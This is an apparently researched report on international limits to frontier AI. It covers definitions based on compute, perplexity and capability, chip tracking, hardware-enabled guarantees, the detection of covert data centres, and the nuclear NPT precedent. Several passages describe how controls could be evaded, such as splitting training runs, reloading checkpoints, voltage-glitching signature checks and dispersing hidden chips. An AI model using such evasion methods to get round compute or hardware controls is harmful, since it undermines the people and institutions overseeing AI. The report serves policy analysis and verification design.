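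They disagree less about whether the danger is real. Scher and colleagues report that Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 percent, and they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risk very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it, and that Anthropic speeds up the race by trying to lead it.

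### Stopping now or later

Some people would accept a halt but would rather wait until AI is closer to being dangerous, so that the world loses less. Scher and colleagues reply that people may not recognize the last safe moment to halt, and that each year of delay puts more chips in more places. They also fear that governments will build secret facilities once they understand the military value of superintelligence.

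Others hope for a short halt because AI could soon do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues agree that this might work if companies were far more cautious than they are today. But early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and more capable ones might be misaligned. Someone would also have to judge whether the AI's solution was correct.

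## How can a treaty or statute define the AI it prohibits?

A ban on general AI agents needs a definition that inspectors can apply before anyone has built the system, because a dangerous agent could do harm during training or soon after it ends. The definition must also leave people free to build useful systems, rest on something measurable, and be hard for developers to evade by redesigning their products to fall just outside it. These requirements conflict. Developers can estimate how much computing a training run will take, but that only loosely indicates how dangerous the system will be. A system's capabilities matter much more, but nobody can observe them until the system exists.

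A treaty or statute can define prohibited AI by its properties, the computing used to train it, its test results, or the catastrophe that lawmakers want to prevent. Applying these definitions to four systems shows how they differ: a protein-structure predictor such as AlphaFold, a driverless car, a current coding agent, and a power-grid controller that has a proof of safety but was trained with a frontier model's help.

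### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* define Aguirre's three properties fairly exactly. A system has strong autonomy if it can perform long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it has a wide scope, does things nobody deliberately trained it to do, and learns new tasks well. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. The number of strong properties determines the system's risk tier, which determines what the authorities require of its developer. One requirement is a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough.

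| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, and controls such as a permanent off switch |
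| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, so it falls in RT-1. Aguirre lists driverless cars as strong in autonomy and weak in generality, but does not classify their intelligence. His test for intelligence, read literally, requires only expert performance at the system's best task, so a car that drives as well as a professional would be strong in two properties and belong in RT-2. A grid controller that works unattended and matches human operators would also belong there. A current coding agent is strong in all three properties, and its developer would need approval before training it.

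However, a developer has to predict a system's tier before training it. Generality in particular often emerges during training, so a system registered as RT-2 could turn out to be RT-3. The computing limit in RT-4 is a backstop for such cases, but it covers any model that "also exceeds" the limit, which could mean every model above it or only those already strong in all three properties. A very large successor to AlphaFold would be illegal only on the first reading.

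### Counting the computing

A compute cap avoids such judgements about a system's character, but lawmakers still have to decide which calculations count. Suppose a laboratory trains a large model with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, uses another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to have it write worked examples, and then trains a small model on those examples with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. This process, called distillation, passes much of a large model's ability to a smaller one. The small model's own training would be below MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Aguirre also counts the large model's training and the writing of the examples, which brings the total to about 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1,700 times the small model's training alone. For a fine-tuned model, which a developer has adapted through further training, he likewise adds together the compute used for the original model, the fine-tuning and the preparation of its data.

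His general rule is that a calculation counts if a different result could have changed the system's output. The count goes back through every AI that contributed and stops where a person made a significant change. This closes the distillation loophole, but if each model writes the code that trains the next, each model's count would include the computing of all its predecessors, and eventually every new model would exceed the cap. A developer might try to stop the count by paying people to edit the code, and a court would then have to decide how much editing is significant. Aguirre also leaves out trial models that people discard. A laboratory could train twenty models with 10²⁶ FLOP each, twice his cap in total, and count only the one its staff preferred.

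*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also from MIRI, accompanies the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would limit each training run to 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training to 10²³ FLOP. Further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training. Without this rule, a developer could train today's best model with almost 10²⁴ more FLOP. Using less precise arithmetic does not lower the count. But a developer might split one model's training into many runs of less than 10²² FLOP, which need no approval, and argue that each is separate.

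Even a perfect count becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a cap has to fall equally fast to keep capability constant:

$$C(t) = C_0 \times 3^{-t}$$

Here C₀ is the original cap and t is the number of years since it took effect. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²⁶ after two years and 4 × 10²⁴ after five. A cap that low could also stop large but harmless narrow systems. The If Anyone Builds It draft would let the agency's director change the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless a council of member states approved it.

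Anthropic's recent figures suggest that some existing compute thresholds are already too high. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress. Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, but has recommended 10²⁵ since June.

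Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 100 times below leading models and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). According to McCandlish's disclosure, the gap is less than a factor of ten for most of the year's Claude models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing, but a reader replied that the largest models may still exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Aguirre's cap would have allowed most of these Claude models, while MIRI's limit would have stopped even gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

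Longer running time also weakens a training limit, because many models do better when they can work on a problem for longer. Aguirre's running cap limits only speed, so a system running at a tenth of the cap, 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, could perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, comparable to the computation used to train a frontier model. What counts as one system is also unclear. Aguirre's definition refers to the computing behind a single series of outputs, but his suggested approximation uses the speed of the whole cluster. A coding service running on 200,000 H100 chips and serving thousands of unrelated customers could comply with the definition but violate the approximation.

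### Perplexity as a legal limit

A limit on perplexity would take better pretraining algorithms into account, which a fixed compute cap does not. Perplexity is OpenAI's proposed measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, with lower scores being better. Kaplan's objection that it misses what models learn afterwards also applies to Anthropic's own models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability scale. A good perplexity score therefore shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a model with a poor score may still be capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also notes that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three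 years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could worsen the score without weakening the model. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect auditors to notice such a crude trick. They are less sure about a company that trains its model to predict several pieces of text at once, since this could be either a way to worsen the score or an ordinary design choice. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

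Kaplan's remaining worry is that companies would turn to riskier reinforcement learning instead. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examined 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. If the same holds for the leading laboratories, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because laboratories would move staff and chips to work that the limit didn't restrict.

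A law would also need a common test. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured its models on its own code. Anthropic's scores use different data and units. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set. Choosing the limit would be harder, because the pace of progress can change. Cotra and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Developers would reach a limit 0.05 below the best current score in about four months at the new pace, compared with more than two years at the old one.

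Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as one part of a slowdown, because governments and laboratories could correct a flawed standard once it existed. They would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms. Otherwise, companies would accumulate better methods they could not yet use, and a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly.

### Capability tests

Tests of finished models come closer to measuring danger, but they happen too late. Inspectors would have to test a model while its developer was still training it. The If Anyone Builds It draft would let them request copies of the model during larger training runs. Kaplan would also place independent auditors inside the laboratories and give them access to models that outsiders cannot use.

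The choice of test matters because most tests stop being informative after a few years. The newsletter Understanding AI cites MMLU, an exam published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent that year, GPT-4 later scored 86.4 percent, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score above 93 percent. A law with a limit of 90 percent would soon have covered every leading model, without separating the dangerous ones from the rest.

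An index that combines benchmark results stays useful for longer. Epoch AI, a research group, places models on a common scale, and Anthropic uses its own version. On Anthropic's version, a limit of 140 would have allowed GPT-4.5 (137) and stopped o1 (142.5), which is the right order if o1 is the more capable model. But no known score marks the point where an AI could cause a catastrophe, so lawmakers would still have to guess where to set the limit.

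A general capability index suits coding agents but would miss a protein predictor such as AlphaFold, which cannot answer exam questions. A test for help with biological weapons might catch a protein predictor that every other definition allows. That result could be a mistake, or the only warning that the system needs controls.

### Bans on an outcome

Lawmakers can also define the prohibited AI by what it could do to humanity. The If Anyone Builds It draft bans any AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought a similar bill before the US Congress in September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, summarizes the bill's definition as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", or that has "sufficient capabilities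 to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity".

The first half of the bill's definition, at least in this summary, leaves unclear how many tasks a system must do better than humans to count as superintelligent. If one task is enough, AlphaFold qualifies because it predicts protein shapes better than humans can. If the system must do better at every task, a very dangerous agent could remain legal because it was bad at one of them. Violations could in some cases bring up to 20 years in prison, so developers would need to know in advance which reading a court would adopt.

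The rest of the definition describes the danger well, but nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, unauthorized development above the computing limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so inspectors would not have to prove what the developer intended or what the system could do. In practice, the computing limits would decide most cases. The broad ban is still useful against dangerous AI built with less computing or by an unforeseen method, but inspectors would then have to prove their case. Sanders and Casar would leave the details to a new federal department and pause the most advanced AI until it writes safety rules.

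### Where the definitions disagree

| System | Properties | Computing | Capability tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | RT-1; free to train | Legal unless very large | Might fail a test on biological weapons | Legal, unless beating people at one task is enough |
| Driverless car | RT-1 or RT-2 | Legal unless very large; MIRI allows for exemptions | Probably legal | Probably legal |
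| Current coding agent | RT-3; needs approval | Mostly below Aguirre's cap; above MIRI's limit | Might fail tests on hacking or AI research | Disputed under the bill; probably legal under the draft if authorized |
| Verified grid controller | Probably RT-2 | Legal if counted alone; possibly illegal if the frontier model counts | Probably legal | Probably legal |

The most important disagreement is over the coding agent. Aguirre's rules would let a company train a new one with official approval, while MIRI's would forbid training one of similar size but let people keep using existing agents. Perplexity would matter only for the coding agent, because the other three systems do not write text, and the result would depend on the score the laboratories chose.

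Whether the grid controller is legal depends on how its training compute is counted. Suppose its training data came from a frontier model trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Under Aguirre's rule, that compute counts toward the controller's total and puts it over his cap, even though the controller does a single job and has a safety proof. If engineers substantially rewrote the data, the frontier model's compute might no longer count, and the controller might be legal. MIRI's limit would count only the controller's own training, which could be small enough to need no permission.

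Combining the definitions would reduce these errors. Inspectors could select projects by the amount of computing they use, because developers can estimate it in advance. The system's properties and test results could then determine what the developer may do, and a broad ban on the outcome could apply to methods that the numerical limits don't cover. The threshold for inspection could be low, since a mistaken inspection does much less harm than a mistaken ban.

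### An exemption for verified AI

Proposals so far only partly define an exemption. Aguirre would exempt AI that is "guaranteed to be safe, secure, and controllable" from his stricter liability rules, but not from the compute cap. The developer would write a safety case, and an agency or an agency-accredited auditor would approve it. Aguirre accepts either a proof or a risk analysis showing negligible expected harm, so a developer could skip the proof. The If Anyone Builds It draft doesn't require a proof either. It would let two-thirds of the council exempt uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology if the agency's director considered them safe.

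If the law exempted AI systems that are proven safe, someone would have to approve the world model and safety specification used in the proof. The proof is easy to check, because a small program can do it and every government can run its own copy. The developer should not write the world model alone, because leaving out a danger makes safety easier to prove. For a power grid, operators and engineers could build the model from records of demand, weather and equipment failures, and a regulator could approve it together with the specification. Every developer would then have to prove its controller safe against the same model. Under a treaty, foreign experts would also have to review the model, because a state could otherwise approve one that makes safety too easy for its own companies to prove. Their review might have to be confidential, since a detailed model of a grid would help an attacker.

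Even a specification written in good faith can permit far too much. Dalrymple's example counts only people who are harmed with the AI in control but would be unharmed with a controller that does nothing. A power grid that nobody balances may soon black out. If that blackout would harm everyone in the region, no harm the AI does to them counts, and the AI could satisfy the specification whatever it did. A regulator could fix this by comparing the AI with the controller the grid already uses, and by measuring how badly people are hurt.

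A proof can also succeed because its assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. To catch this, the certifier can compare the model with records of past days, including blackouts, and reject the model if it rules out something that happened. The certifier can also submit controllers that engineers have made dangerous on purpose. If one of them passes, the model or the specification is too weak. These tests don't show that the model is complete, so the certificate should lapse, and a backup should take over, when conditions on the real grid fall outside the range the model allows or when anyone changes the controller.

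The certificate must also cover every way the system can act. A gatekeeper that blocks dangerous commands to the power grid is useful even if an unverified agent writes the commands, but it doesn't restrict what that agent does over the internet. So a developer who has verified only the gatekeeper should not get an exemption for the agent.

The frontier model that helped train the controller should get no exemption either. Otherwise, a company could train any agent and justify it with one verified product. But once the controller has its own proof, the frontier model's computing should not count toward the controller's total, or the exemption would be useless to most developers who rely on such help. A general coding agent could hardly qualify, because its developer would need a world model of everything users might ask it to do.

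## How could compliance with limits be checked?

A state that accepts a limit on AI will want to know whether its rivals are keeping to it. In Dalrymple's game, a player should hold back only if it is at least 57 percent sure that its rival will too. A safety proof for one system cannot show that a rival has no other system in a hidden building.

States also need to detect violations quickly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports a simple model of an AI treaty. In the model, the treaty is stable if others would detect a violation early enough to hold the violator's chance of winning the race to 75 percent or less, the race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. If losing is worth nothing, violating the treaty is then worth at most 0.75 ×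 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1, which is the value of keeping it. If slow detection raised the chance of winning to 95 percent, the risk of catastrophe would have to be about 30 percent to deter a violation.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide compliance checking into tracking new chips, monitoring chips at known sites, and finding chips at unknown sites. They conclude that even if a violation took very little computing, tracking and monitoring would remain feasible, but finding hidden chips would not.

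### Chip records and declared sites

Inspectors could record each new advanced AI chip at the factory and follow it to the data centre that installs it, because nearly all such chips depend on a few companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the necessary lithography machines. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, states would register every cluster above the 16-chip limit within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner could not declare chips broken and keep using them.

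Such records would reveal a missing shipment, but they are much less useful for tracking chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings. It relied on public sources and looked only for large facilities, so governments with access to sales records could do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Factory monitoring could start soon after an agreement because there are so few factories, though it would have to include China's growing chip industry. If all new chips were tracked, the hidden stock would matter less each year, since AI chips are typically useful for only a few years.

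At declared data centres, inspectors can use existing technology to count chips and compare them with the register. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests two other methods that also need no new technology: comparing buildings with their plans to find hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do, and using security cameras to show whether anyone removes or alters a chip.

Checking undeclared sites requires a right to inspect on suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no state has ever used this right. An AI treaty could include the same right, but its members might be just as reluctant to accuse each other.

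### Monitoring what the chips do

Counting chips does not show whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors can measure power, heat and network traffic from outside the chip. With 2025 methods, training required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so inspectors could permit only slow cables at sites meant to run existing models. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from ordinary use because it involves much of the same work.

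Under a stricter method, the operator declares which programs ran on which data, and inspectors rerun a sample to see whether they get the same results. The operator can also account for all the computing a site could have done. A site with 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. To rule out a secret training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the operator must account for about 97 percent of that capacity, which is difficult if chips sometimes stand idle or run inefficiently. If the cap were 10²⁷ FLOP, the site could not exceed it in 90 days even by using all its capacity for one training run.

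*Keep the Future Human* would require any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s, to get regular permission from a remote "governor" that receives data on the cluster's use.

Cameras and power meters are available now, but reliable ways to tell permitted work from forbidden work are still under development. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether external measurements can cover every chip that lacks built-in security. If inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing, Scher and colleagues propose that its owner switch it off and let inspectors confirm that it stays off. This works with any chip, but the owner loses the use of it.

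### Provably compliant hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose gatekeeper chips that run a program only if it comes with a valid proof that running it will meet a specification held on the chip. The system stores the result of each check, so it checks each program only once. One existing proof checker, for a well-known library of formal mathematics, has only about 300 lines of code. A further set of rules determines who may change the specification and how, for example by a vote.

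The same hardware could enforce several treaty rules. A chip could be designed to need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working. A regulator would issue the tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its machines. If the tokens expired quickly, the regulator could stop the project by ending the supply. A program could also have an expiry date. A chip with a satellite positioning receiver could work only in a permitted area, provided its owner could not fake the signal.

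Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs about behaviour, such as a proof that an AI never invents a bioweapon. They think large neural networks are too messy for this, and expect AI to translate what the networks have learned into ordinary code that is easier to verify. Until that works, a chip that required such proofs could not run today's leading language models. A treaty could instead require only a proof that a program stops after a set number of operations, which can be produced without understanding what the network has learned. But a developer could divide a large training run among many programs and chips, each with a valid proof, so enforcing a limit would also require counting the operations across all of them.

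### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and colleagues, including Ammann and Dalrymple, propose a way to check compliance in work commissioned by ARIA. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which would check how the owner uses the chip and sign statements about it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a strong version in which everything entering or leaving the chip passes through an "interlock". The interlock encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. The guarantee processor can therefore identify which chips are working together, and it can repeat a random sample of calculations to confirm that the AI chip did what its owner declared.

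To count a training run, each interlock keeps a list with a separate entry for every chip that could have influenced its data. Let Lᵢ(k) be the number of operations by chip k on the list of chip i. When chip j sends data to chip i, it also sends its list, and chip i updates every entry:

$$L_i(k) \leftarrow \max\big(L_i(k),\,L_j(k)\big), \qquad \text{total}_i = \sum_k L_i(k)$$

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips added up running totals, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. If they instead kept a list with a separate entry for each chip, A would have 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Even for a million chips, the list would take only about 30 megabytes. The list can leave out work that never reaches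 another chip, such as failed attempts at a task that the developer throws away.

A developer might try to evade the count of training compute by saving a half-trained model and later reloading it as new data. Petrie and Aarne would require either that an auditor confirm where large amounts of outside data came from, or that there be a delay before the chips accept the data. If each run could use up to 10²⁶ FLOP and the delay were three months, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP this way would take at least 30 months.

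Each chip would hold the public keys of n parties and accept an update to its rules only if at least k of those parties had signed it. If both the United States and China had to sign, neither could loosen the limit alone. Chips could also require a new licence every few months, to prevent owners from ignoring updates. But if each licence needed both signatures, either state could stop all the chips by refusing to sign. A slow basic mode that nobody can revoke would reduce this danger, but it would make a security flaw in that mode very hard to fix.

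Dalrymple originally wanted the chips to enforce everything automatically, without reporting to any authority or revealing where they were. He and his co-authors concluded that early versions could not do this. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for it to check. The devices would also be too new to trust without occasional inspections, and inspectors would need to know where to find them.

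### Tampering and older chips

Formal verification can show that the guarantee processor follows its rules, but an attacker may target the physical hardware instead. For example, some chips check a signature before loading their basic software. An attacker can make this check pass when it should fail by disturbing the voltage at exactly the right moment. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that sensors would detect every physically possible attack, and list this among the unsolved problems.

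A chip's enclosure can contain a fine electrical mesh that detects drilling or cutting. The enclosure could then erase the chip's secret keys or destroy the chip with a surge of current. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

If a treaty allows inspections, the enclosure may only need to show whether it has been damaged. A violator would have to open thousands of enclosures without leaving a visible trace on any that inspectors later examine. If the owner had damaged 10 percent of the enclosures, inspectors who examined 50 at random and recognized all damage would have a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one damaged enclosure. At 1 percent, the chance would be about 39 percent, so reliably detecting small violations would require larger samples.

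None of this will be ready for a treaty signed in 2026. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with built-in guarantees would replace others in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers begin serious work. If they began now, that would be between 2030 and 2034. Adding guarantees to existing machines, perhaps through their network cards, could take two to four years if the parts fit together easily. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant recent progress on such mechanisms. For now, older chips would have to stay in monitored buildings or be switched off.

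### How large a hidden site would have to be

These methods work when inspectors know where the chips are. How much a hidden site matters depends on the cap, as the calculation below for the H100 shows. An H100 might in practice perform 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40 percent of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and the power figures are scaled from that estimate. The last column follows the judgement of Scher and colleagues.

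| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 kW | 5 years | 5,000 years | Difficult |
| 100 | 130 kW | 290 days | 790 years | May be difficult |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 29 days | 79 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 days | 8 years | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 290 days | Easy |

Under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to look for sites with only a few hundred chips. To exceed Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP quickly, a violator would need tens of thousands of H100s, and a site that large is hard to hide. The high cap is much easier to check, but it permits more dangerous models. The low cap leaves a margin for failure because not every violation would produce a frontier model. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could exceed the low cap within a month but would need about eight years to reach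 10²⁶ FLOP.

Newer chips make hiding easier because fewer are needed. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so about 440 B200s could replace 1,000 H100s, and seven could replace 16. Lower-precision arithmetic also saves time, and 16 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half of top speed would need two years instead of five.

Power use matters more for detection than the number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. After five years at that rate, a 13-megawatt site could do the work of more than 100,000 H100s and exceed even the high cap within a year.

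A violator could also spread the chips out. A thousand H100s would fit in 63 buildings with 16 in each, and each building would need only about as much power as three home electric-car chargers. Scher and colleagues would count the chips as one cluster if they worked together, but inspectors would first have to discover that they did. Guarantee processors could limit which chips exchange data, but hidden older chips would not have them. Slow connections between buildings make training across them less efficient, which is why MIRI's draft also restricts research on improving such training.

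### Searching for covert projects

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment, though Koopmanschap and Barten say this works reliably only above about 10 megawatts. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above that size at around 500 worldwide, few enough for intelligence agencies to examine individually. A determined state could still try to hide a large one. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that generate enough electricity for 100,000 H100 chips, so a secret site might not need the public grid. Instruments that detect underground construction may not be able to tell a data centre from another kind of bunker. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether data centres hidden on the seabed could be detected, which nobody had seriously investigated before.

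Spies, intercepted messages and financial records can reveal projects that satellites miss, and intelligence agencies already use all of these. Whistleblowers may be more useful, because even a small secret project needs people who know what it is for. Scher suggests paying them, as the American financial regulator does. The regulator gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants in authoritarian states may care more about safety than money, so Scher also suggests asylum for them and their families. Governments could set up such a programme quickly, but smaller projects have fewer potential informants, and a project may need hardly any people as AI takes over more of the research.

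Checking a ban on AI research would depend especially on monitoring researchers, because much of their work needs little computing. Scher cites an analysis of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these methods with fewer than eight H100 chips or their equivalent, an amount he considers effectively undetectable. The people able to do such work would be easier to track, since there are perhaps tens of thousands of them, and inspectors could interview them. Scher also expects criminal penalties to cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

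Scher and colleagues, like Koopmanschap and Barten, estimate the size of site that investigators could find, not the probability of finding a particular project. That probability also depends on how long the project runs. If investigators had a 20 percent chance each year of finding a certain site, they would have a 67 percent chance over five years, but less than a 2 percent chance during a 29-day training run. The best opportunity to find a fast project may therefore come before training starts, while its owners are gathering chips, installing power and hiring staff.

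### Military secrets

Inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who reads training code might learn how to build a better model, and the data centre being inspected might also process intelligence reports or weapons designs. MIRI's draft would let inspectors examine code and data but not remove storage devices. Sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other states might consider this unfair. It would also be easier to hide a training run at a site that foreigners rarely enter.

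Guarantee processors could help by reporting only that a run stayed below the limit. The military would then have to trust that the processor was not spying on it and that no foreign power could use the processor to shut down military computers in a war. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and letting each side check whether randomly chosen chips match it. Another option is to use three processors from different manufacturers and act only when two agree.

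Armed forces might more readily accept a processor that can report violations but cannot stop the chip. Petrie and colleagues argue that such a device would give states no new power of coercion. It could alert other states to a violation, but they would have to stop the violation by other means.

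## What did the nuclear nonproliferation bargain trade, and did it work?

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to build them and accepted foreign inspections, partly in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. Proposals to restrain AI often borrow from the treaty. Its usefulness as a model depends on whether the offer worked or most countries would have stayed away from the bomb anyway.

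### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

The United States was offering nuclear technology to other countries before the treaty existed. In 1946, it proposed international control of atomic energy, but could not agree on terms with the Soviet Union. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower suggested instead that governments give some of their nuclear material to a new international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. Meanwhile, the United States supplied reactors and training directly to friendly countries, which promised to use them peacefully.

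This generosity also spread the ability to make bomb fuel, as Carl Robichaud recounts in the magazine *Asterisk*. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A secret study he had received a month earlier listed eight likely candidates and predicted that many more would follow as the cost of a bomb fell by a factor of two to five. Both superpowers wanted to prevent this, and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965.

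### What each side gave

The treaty has eleven articles. These contain the exchange:

| Article | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. |
| II | All other members may not make or acquire nuclear weapons. |
| III | These other members must accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. No member may export such material, or equipment for making it, without inspection. |
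| IV | Every member has a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members able to help others with it must do so. |
| VI | All members must pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. |
| IX | A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. |
| X | A member may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. |

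The bargain was unequal because five countries could keep their weapons and Article VI gave them no deadline for disarming. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, and many other governments complained that it did not protect them well enough from attack.

Inspections were also weak at first. Inspectors checked only what a government declared, which is how Iraq hid a weapons programme until the early 1990s. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more access, and about 140 states have accepted it. But Article IV of the treaty still lets members enrich uranium or extract plutonium for peaceful purposes, so a country can come very close to a bomb without breaking the treaty.

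### Does membership reduce weapons programmes?

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Since India's first test in 1974, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired them, and South Africa later dismantled its six. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn from the treaty, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and its inspections.

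This record is much better than the forecasts, but that does not show the treaty was the reason. A government that never wanted a bomb loses nothing by joining, while one that wants a bomb has a reason to stay out, as India, Pakistan and Israel did. Members would then have fewer weapons programmes than non-members even if the treaty changed nobody's mind. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes this selection problem as the main obstacle to measuring the treaty's effect. Of the 13 quantitative studies it covers, six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

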